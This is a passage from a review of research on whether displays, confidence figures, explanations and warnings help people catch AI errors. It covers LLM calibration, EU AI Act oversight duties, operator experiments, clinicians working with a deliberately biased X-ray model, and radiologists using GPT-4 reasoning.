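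ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models. They used the Brier score, which is the average of:

(stated confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing because the score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 100% confidence scores 0.40, while someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. An operator would still be better off using the model's answers than guessing, but should ignore its stated confidence.

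*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of a model's probabilities over the words it might produce is a substantially better guide to whether its answer is correct, but operators rarely see this measure, and many vendors don't make it available.

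Still, a model's stated confidence has some basis in its internal computation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 study which found that models compute their confidence automatically while producing an answer, then retrieve it when asked. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal of whether an answer is right is separate from the one that drives the stated figure. A model may therefore contain useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the user. Another way to estimate its uncertainty is to ask the same question ten times and show how often the answers agree, although a model with a consistent bias could give the same wrong answer every time.

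Links to sources give the operator something outside the model to check, but the linked page may not support the sentence beside it. Endsley also warns that an AI's conclusions may be only partly justified and its sources cherry-picked. It also matters whether the system wrote its answer from the documents or found them afterwards. Showing the relevant passage next to the claim would let a doctor check one against the other in seconds, but would not reveal a contrary study that the system left out.

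Many models can also show written reasoning. A tester could check whether it reflects how the model reached its answer by changing one detail, such as a patient's race, and running the model again. If the recommendation changes but the reasoning never mentions race, the reasoning has left out something that affected the recommendation. An operator who sees only one answer cannot make this comparison, so reasoning text is a poor way to detect social bias in a single case. It can still expose plain mistakes. A nurse who reads "the patient has no history of kidney disease" and can see a dialysis catheter knows something is wrong, whether or not that sentence influenced the model's answer.

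### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's rules cover much of this information but do not require it to appear on the operator's screen. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also cover its performance on specific groups and specify the input data it needs.

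For the intensive care tool, those instructions might well mention that lactate results must be recent and that the tool is less accurate for patients over 80. But the instructions go to the hospital, and a nurse on a night shift may never read them. They also cannot include a weakness that the provider doesn't know about and couldn't foresee.

Article 14 is closer to the nurse's needs. According to the European Commission's page on it, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system safely. This could justify a warning about an unfamiliar patient, but the article does not specify one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act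 for a focus on providers that does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Even with two people checking, both may accept a wrong match if they see the AI's result before making their own judgment.

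In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and AI medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules.

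If the intensive care tool counts as one of those devices, the duties for it begin in August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Providers and users of those public systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older tool with none of these protections. Newer tools might also lack most of them, because the law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

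## Do real-time displays help operators catch AI errors?

A real-time display protects people from a failing AI only if it helps them catch more of the AI's mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulations where one person supervises machines and software suggests what to do. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 such experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). About half had a military setting, and none were in medicine. Most results favour displays, but they come largely from tasks in which the software was wrong often enough for people to expect errors.

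### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to play an operator in charge of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an AI agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Participants chose between them using messages they had received about patrols, the state of the vehicles and the commander's intentions. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because of such outside information.

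Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays in detail. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and in a graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty by making a wedge or a vehicle's icon see-through and adding a note such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

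| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

Adding the reasoning raised correct acceptance by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty raised them by a further 2 and 14 points. (The first row of the table comes from subtracting the reported gains, and the last column applies the earlier sensitivity formula to these averages.) The displays made people better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just more trusting or more suspicious.

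The correct rejection rate matters most, because someone who always accepted plan A would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. That person would still choose correctly in 62.5% of missions. Participants did only slightly better with the plan-only display, choosing correctly in about 68% of missions, but they reached 86% with all the information.

The agent's mistakes were relatively easy to catch with the display, though. Like the nurse who had seen the dialysis catheter, participants had been told a fact that counted against the advice. The information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was not, and it helped them see that the agent had missed this fact. An operator without such a fact would presumably benefit less.

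The agent was also wrong unusually often. Suppose that plan A were wrong in only one mission in ten and people behaved exactly as they did with the fullest display. They would choose correctly this often:

0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 81% ≈ 88%

Someone who always accepted plan A would score 90%. The careful operator could still be better if following a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one. People would also probably accept more plans from a more reliable agent. Even so, the gain in the experiment does not carry over directly to a system that rarely fails.

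### When more information hurts

A convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, had less encouraging results. Participants guided vehicles through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw the reason for each (such as dense fog in the area), and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. People who saw the reason without the report's age accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw no reason. People who saw both did not do significantly better than those who saw no reason.

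This casts some doubt on the idea that showing the date of old intelligence would expose it as outdated. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. An hour after a report of fog, the operator can't tell whether the fog has lifted. A date probably helps most when the operator also knows how quickly that kind of information becomes outdated.

Other experiments in Bhaskara's review had conflicting results about showing uncertainty. When Selkowitz and colleagues tested the display for the supply-carrying robot, people understood the robot's reasoning and its likely future best when they could see predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, their understanding was no longer significantly better than with the simpler versions. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may make a system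 seem less usable and less trustworthy. Some loss of trust may be deserved, but people may stop looking at a display they find tiresome to use.

Where the information appears may matter as much as what it is. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with participants who were licensed operators, according to Van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two experiments, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, partly through markings next to those components. Operators responded faster, detected more deviations and found the work less demanding.

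In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and dedicated screens showed its past and current activities. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that people could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. The automation also differed between the experiments, so the results do not prove that the separate screens caused the poorer detection.

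Someone supervising an AI agent that writes software is in a similar position, with the code in one window and a log of the agent's activity in another. The nuclear result suggests that a fuller log could make the supervisor worse at noticing problems in the code. The comparison is loose, because a power plant keeps changing while the operator reads, whereas a supervisor can review the code after reading the log.

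### What the reviews found

In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens calls transparency one of the great successes of research on people and automation. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2022. Transparency reduced the harm from an automation failure in 12 of them, sometimes eliminating it, and increased the harm in none. This is the most direct evidence that displays help when a system fails. But a count of studies doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and the convoy and nuclear experiments show that additional information can do harm.

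Van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect either, because the 17 experiments reported their statistics too differently. They grouped the experiments by what people had to do. In six, people had to accept or reject proposals. Four of these reported how well people judged the proposals, and in three of the four, transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. People who supervised a system and could step in also tended to benefit. The results were unclear for people who only watched, partly because few of those experiments measured performance.

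The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, mostly students and members of the public. Four had experienced participants, but in two of these, which studied self-driving cars, the experts were ordinary drivers.

The largest pooled analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), covered 81 studies. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, which conventionally mean about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations, and improved situation awareness. But people also depended on the automation more, which makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret.

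Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. Without a transparent display, people accept 85% of its good advice and reject 60% of its bad advice. With one, they accept 95% of the good and reject only 50% of the bad. Their accuracy is:

without: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%

with: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

A team using a real-time display could become more accurate overall while catching fewer of the AI's errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some research, transparency biased people towards agreeing with the automation enough to make them less accurate. An average that combines how often people accept correct advice with how often they reject incorrect advice therefore cannot show whether displays expose the AI's failures.

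A rival analysis, Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), is much more sceptical. It found 46 experiments that met stricter criteria, including random assignment, but little evidence for transparency as a general principle. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes one of the calculations, which pooled ten comparable studies and did not establish that transparency improved performance on average.

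Ten studies may be too few to reveal a real benefit, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies. The objection to combining very different displays is still a good one, because "transparency" in this research can mean a coloured icon, a paragraph of reasons or a robot that talks. Even a reliable average would leave a buyer unsure about any particular product. For example, if the average gain were 0.5 and the true effect varied between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one system in six would make people perform worse.

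### Expected mistakes and surprises

Van de Merwe and colleagues do not describe any of their 17 experiments as a test of AI bias. Most of the evidence on wrong advice concerns ordinary unreliability. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, for example, each participant received nine wrong recommendations in 24 missions, so after the first few they had good reason to check the next one.

The failures in Wickens's 15 studies are closer to brittleness, but Wickens treats the "black swan", a failure so rare that the user has never met one, as a distinct case. Such failures are hard to study because each participant can be surprised only once. Suppose that half of people catch a first failure with an ordinary display and 70% catch it with a transparent one. Researchers would need about 186 people, 93 in each group, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The largest experiment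 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had fewer participants than that.

A test of bias would need yet another design. The system would have to consistently misjudge one group, such as older patients, and participants would have to see enough of these cases to have a chance of noticing. The display that worked well for Mercado and colleagues would probably help much less here. Its see-through icons marked uncertain information, and a biased system can report just as much confidence for the patients it misjudges.

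Transparency might even remove a check that would have exposed the bias. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people verified the automation less when it was more transparent, and their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers counted less checking and faster decisions as benefits. Less checking is a benefit if the display has already answered people's questions, but if a system gives sensible-looking reasons for a biased recommendation, people may skip a check they needed. Raising the stakes worked better in this experiment. On high-risk missions, people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice, though their workload was also higher.

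### Confidence figures and open routes

A confidence figure is the simplest thing to add to a recommendation, but the results have been poor. The National Academies committee describes a 1994 experiment in which Endsley and Kiris compared showing the system's confidence as percentages, bars, rankings and categories such as high, medium and low. The advice did not significantly improve performance, even for novices. Most of the formats slowed people down, but with categories they decided slightly faster than when the system gave no confidence information.

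The committee describes a 1990 study by Selcon in two ways. In its chapter on transparency, it says decisions took longer when the system's confidence levels were high. In its chapter on bias, it says decisions took longer when several options had similar confidence levels. Both could be true if the options had similarly high confidence levels. A designer could group near-equal options and tell the operator that the system cannot separate them, but this would help only if similarity causes the delay. Similarity is the more plausible cause, since scores of 81% and 79% give a person almost no help in choosing.

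*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested transparency and information about the automation's confidence in one experiment. Participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Greater transparency made them more accurate, but confidence information did not.

One possible reason is that a confidence figure often gives people nothing to act on. Suppose an operator working alone would be right 70% of the time, and the system's stated confidence is accurate and varies between 75% and 95%. Following the advice is always the better bet, so the operator can ignore the number. The number changes the best decision only when it falls below 70%. Even then, the operator can't tell from it what is wrong with the advice, whereas a reason such as "fastest route, assuming clear weather" gives an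 operator who can see fog something to check.

The committee cites a positive result from Kunze and colleagues, in which uncertainty information helped people take over from an automated system, though it also increased their workload. A driver who sees confidence dropping can get ready before having to decide anything, and the figure may be more useful for that than for choosing between two plans. The bigger problem with language models is that their stated confidence is often wrong, and a format that people can read faster would not correct it.

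When a display shows constraints, operators don't have to decide how far to trust the software. In a study by Friesen and colleagues, helicopter pilots chose better when they saw constraints and several paths instead of a single route. The pilots could compare the routes themselves, so they did not need to estimate how often the system was right.

This is encouraging, but the worse routes only used extra fuel and time, so the experiment shows that pilots improved on mediocre advice, not that they would catch a sudden failure. Such a display also depends on its map. If a power line is missing from the map, every route on the screen may run through that line. Many decisions have no equivalent of a map. A nurse can compare a patient's readings with normal ranges, but no screen can mark where the patient stops being safe.

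### Before, during or after the task?

Endsley wants this information on the screen while people work, but Miller thinks busy operators need it beforehand or afterwards. They disagree partly about workload, which researchers have measured.

The measurements seem to support Endsley. Mercado and colleagues found that neither workload nor response time rose as they added information. Only two studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues recorded a higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read. Other studies found no change or a lower workload, perhaps because people no longer had to work out what the system was doing.

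However, low average workload does not always mean that people are using the information well. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, report a case in which effort and complacent behaviour increased together, so people can evidently work harder at reading a display and still let the agent decide.

Miller's argument also concerns people with no time to spare, and most laboratory tasks leave some. Suppose recommendations arrive at random, four a minute on average, and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one. The operator is busy for 40 seconds in every minute. If b is the share of time the operator is busy and t is the time per recommendation, the standard formula for a queue like this gives an average wait of:

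wait = (b × t) ÷ [2 × (1 − b)]

If an operator is busy two-thirds of the time and spends 10 seconds on each recommendation, a new recommendation waits 10 seconds on average before the operator gets to it. If extra information adds four seconds of reading to each one, the operator is busy for 56 seconds in every minute and the average wait rises to 98 seconds. Those four seconds would hardly matter in an experiment that presented one mission at a time, but an operator with little spare time could get to a warning too late for it to be useful.

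Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that researchers had not tested whether time pressure would weaken the benefits of transparency. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes a later experiment that gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. Less time made them less accurate and increased their workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy, which suggests that busy people can still use a display. But it did not offset the harm from time pressure, so a better display does not justify halving the time staff have to decide.

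People also differ in how much they can take in. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), greater transparency improved accuracy only for people with better control over their attention. An average gain can therefore hide a group of operators whom the display doesn't help. Tired or interrupted staff may well be among them, although the experiment compared different people rather than the same people on different shifts.

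Two obvious remedies have not helped much. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information to see, but these operators were no more accurate than those with a fixed display. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, when people trusted the system more or less than its reliability warranted, it prompted them to take their time and check the display carefully. The prompts did not improve accuracy. Transparency itself improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload.

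Endsley and Miller are each right about different kinds of information. Staff can't know in advance that a patient's blood test is missing, so only a display can show them in time. But a model's tendency to underestimate risk in people over 80 is the same on every shift, so staff can learn about it before they start and don't need a reminder for every elderly patient. Neither approach helps in unfamiliar conditions if nobody has found the weakness and the system cannot detect that anything is unusual.

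Wickens recommends both teaching people about a system beforehand and giving them a real-time display. Before they use the system, they should learn how it works and when it fails, for example that a car's sensors may miss low-contrast objects in poor visibility. The display should be simple and make it easy to check the raw data. Wickens also recommends letting operators experience a failure during training, because experience teaches people more reliably than a description and they would then have seen a failure before they meet one at work.

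## Do explanations and warnings expose a biased system?

Wickens's advice to teach people when a system fails works only if somebody already knows when it fails. Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians see for themselves when an AI is relying on the wrong thing, and so know to ignore it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning.

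### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that hope directly with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. On two cases without AI, they got 73.0% of these diagnoses right.

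Six more cases came with an AI's ratings for the three diseases. In three of these cases, the ratings came from models trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, they came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

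| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models cut accuracy to about 62%, or 64% with heatmaps. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have done nothing or helped a fair amount, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have restored less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

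The heatmaps also seem to have helped about as much when the model was good (1.5 points) as when it was biased (2.3 points), although the estimates are too rough to compare closely. If the heatmaps had helped by letting clinicians detect bias, they should have helped mostly when the model was biased.

Lack of training may be part of the reason. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Clinicians who don't know that a model can respond to a patient's age have little reason to look for signs of it. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

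### Why a correct heatmap can hide a bias

In one of the biased cases shown by the University of Michigan, the patient did not have pneumonia, and the heatmap marked the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. The heatmap correctly marked the areas the model used. The researchers had trained the model to predict age, which it could do from features such as bone density, and had presented its output as a rating for pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia despite the heatmap.

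To benefit from this heatmap, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model rather than where the disease is. They must then notice that the lungs are unmarked, recognise that the bones are a clue to age, and conclude that the rating is not about pneumonia. If four in five clinicians managed each step, independently of the others, only 41% would manage all four. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

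Even clinicians who recognise the bias from the heatmap learn only to disregard the AI. The heatmap does not show what is wrong with the patient, so they must rely on their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time. A perfect explanation of a biased model could therefore recover the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost, but probably not much more.

Bones were also an unusually easy clue because they are clearly not part of the lungs. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. On a chest X-ray, breast tissue overlaps the lower lungs, where a doctor might look for fluid caused by heart failure. A heatmap highlighting that area would look sensible, because it shows which part of the image influenced the model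 but not what feature the model used there or whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Some biases would not show up on a heatmap. For example, a model might use the same patch of lung in every patient and predict a 30% risk whenever that patch has a certain amount of shading. If the true risk is 30% for younger patients with that shading and 50% for older ones, the model is biased, but the heatmaps for both groups will look the same.

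Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object more broadly to explanations that software produces after a model has given its output. They argue that if such an explanation matched everything the model computed, the model would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. They conclude that any explanation of an opaque model must be either unfaithful to it or of unknown faithfulness.

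This proves less than it seems to, because a heatmap can leave out nearly all of a model's calculations and still correctly show that the model used the bones. The Michigan heatmap did correctly show this, so a more faithful one might not have helped. Afroogh and colleagues make a stronger case when they recommend having experts check an AI's predictions against real outcomes, because records of outcomes can show a pattern across patients.

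Explanations have also added little in ordinary use, when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had a type of heatmap, but the further gain from the heatmap was not significant. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Yet the imaging review also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that doctors like its explanations without knowing whether the explanations help them catch errors.

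### Do people read explanations?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust and were surprised by how little time people spent on explanations. Their participants, recruited online, predicted whether university students in Portugal would finish their degrees or drop out. They answered once alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. Most also saw highlighting, a bar chart or text explaining which facts about the student had counted towards the suggestion. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

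In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The researchers admit that the hidden instruction was a harsh test. It came with the easiest student in the set, and everyone who saw it had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had no reason to read on. People took longer over an explanation when it might have helped them decide. They took nearly twice as long over their second answer when the AI disagreed with their first, and about four times as long with a text explanation as with none.

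Answering quickly did not seem to make people less accurate either. They got 75.1% of their final answers right when they took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20, presumably because the questions they answered quickly were mostly easy. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised overall accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73.3% they could have reached by copying the AI every time.

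Skipping the explanation when an AI agrees with a person's judgment is a sensible way to save time, but it gives little protection against a bias they share. If both give too much weight to debt when predicting whether a student will drop out, they will tend to agree that students in debt will drop out. The person will then spend the least time on the explanation in those cases. The face-matching system that gave its answer only when it disagreed with the person had the same weakness.

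### Reasoning from a language model

Doctors can check a language model's written explanation against medical knowledge more easily than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. Each of the others had help from GPT-4, which is well behind current models, in the form of a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

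| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

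The last column does not support that conclusion. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no reasoning. The advice with reasoning was slightly better, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, but the difference was not significant.

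The researchers point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. When they instead used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning still did better. Good reasoning may have persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have doubted. That would be valuable when the model is accurate, but it would not protect against a biased model.

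The list of five did surprisingly badly. Radiologists who saw one mostly gave GPT-4's first choice even when it was wrong, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon. These figures are imprecise, because GPT-4 was wrong on only seven of the 20 cases with the list and on four with step-by-step reasoning. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without help. The errors followed no pattern, so the experiment tested whether doctors can catch a mistake, not whether they can detect a bias.

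### Can more transparency make judgement worse?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that an explanation that fails to expose an AI's error can do harm by making the AI look competent. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes they could study. They counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

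Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more switches to wrong answers. But among people who held these beliefs equally, those who found the AI more transparent were less likely to switch to a wrong answer. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from wrong answers to right ones.

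If this is correct, an average could hide two opposing effects. Suppose explanations prevent 30 wrong switches by revealing flaws and cause another 30 by making people trust the AI more. A comparison of people with and without explanations would show no difference, and the result might be mistaken for evidence that nobody had paid attention to the explanations.

However, the evidence for these separate effects is weaker than it would be for a simple comparison, because the researchers controlled who saw explanations but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. Some people may have said they trusted the AI because they had just followed it. Still, the idea fits Benk and Miller's experiment, in which a recommendation with an explanation shifted people's evidence threshold more than any other design.

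Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a different reason why transparency might do harm. They propose that explanations make people question their own reasoning, which uses up mental resources and wears away their sense of control until they disengage. In their model, a person's sense of control grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the amount of information, I:

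rate = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here μ₀ is the natural rate of recovery, and β and γ set how quickly information wears the person down. With illustrative values of 6 for μ₀ and 1 for both β and γ, the net rate is zero when I is 2. The person's sense of control tends to grow when there is less information than that and shrink when there is more. The model also includes random fluctuations in attention.

Margondai and Mouloua build the paradox into their formula by assuming that β and γ are positive. They also assume that the quality of decisions rises with information and then falls. They simulated what would follow if these assumptions were true, but tested no new participants. The model does make testable predictions, such as that people with more working memory will stay engaged for longer.

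They also cite an experiment by Wanner and colleagues in which physicians achieved 55% with "global" explanations, which describe how a model works overall, and 81–87% with "local" ones, which cover a single case. This large difference is between two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that people would do better with none. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles, workload did not rise as the display gave more information.

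More transparency can clearly impair judgement in particular settings, as with the separate screens in the nuclear simulator. But there is no good evidence yet of a general point beyond which more information makes people's judgement worse. Margondai and Mouloua conclude from their model that information should be withheld when a person's resources are low. The risk is that a nurse at the end of a night shift, for example, would get the least information about the AI when they were least able to manage without it.

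### What a warning can do

A warning is much easier for people to use than an explanation because they only have to remember that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, using the tissue samples of dark and light cells from their 2023 experiments. The simulated AI labelled 60 samples and again mislabelled every sample of one kind, either those with 40% dark cells or those with 60%. People then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

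The first experiment split 175 students into three groups. One read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one read that 80% were correct, and one read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third also included a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

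| Experiment and group | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| First: no information | 29% | 19% |
| First: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third: general warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments. Although "20% wrong" and "80% correct" mean the same thing, only the group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. The two warned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for preferring one wording is suggestive at best.

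In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who had read it still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone. Vicente and Matute see a benefit after the AI was turned off, because the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group's error rate, 15%, was between those of the other two groups, and the experiment cannot establish which it was closer to.

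The warnings also did not clearly stop people from carrying the AI's bias over to new cases. When people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled, their answers leaned toward its bias about as much with a warning as without one.

The warnings did not appear to make people reject good advice, since their errors on the other samples hardly changed. That may be because the task was easy, and someone who doubted the AI could look again and see which colour was in the majority. With an ambiguous X-ray, a second look might not resolve the doubt, and a general warning could lead people to reject the AI's advice when it was right. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. They also cite Vered and colleagues, whose participants knew about the AI's limitations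 and followed its wrong advice anyway.

### Knowing how often and knowing where

After the first experiment, Vicente and Matute asked the students how often the AI had been wrong. It had been wrong 10 times in 60, or 16.7%. The students who had read nothing about its accuracy gave the closest estimate, 22.3% on average. Those who had read "20% wrong" said 27.3%, and those who had read "80% correct" said 35%. So the group that followed the AI's biased advice most also estimated its error rate most accurately. Individual estimates varied a good deal, but the third experiment had a similar result, and both groups that used the AI gave estimates averaging about 20%.

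An error rate tells people how much to rely on a system in general. It does not tell them which answers to reject. To see how much this matters, suppose that someone doing a harder version of the task would be right 75% of the time alone, on every kind of sample. If they follow the AI on all 60 samples, they get 50 right, or 83%. If they know that it is wrong on ten but not which ten, they might use their own judgement on ten samples chosen at random:

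(50 × 83.3% + 10 × 75%) ÷ 60 ≈ 82%

That is slightly worse than following it blindly. If they know that the AI is always wrong on samples with 40% dark cells, they can use their own judgement on those ten and follow it on the rest:

(50 × 100% + 10 × 75%) ÷ 60 ≈ 96%

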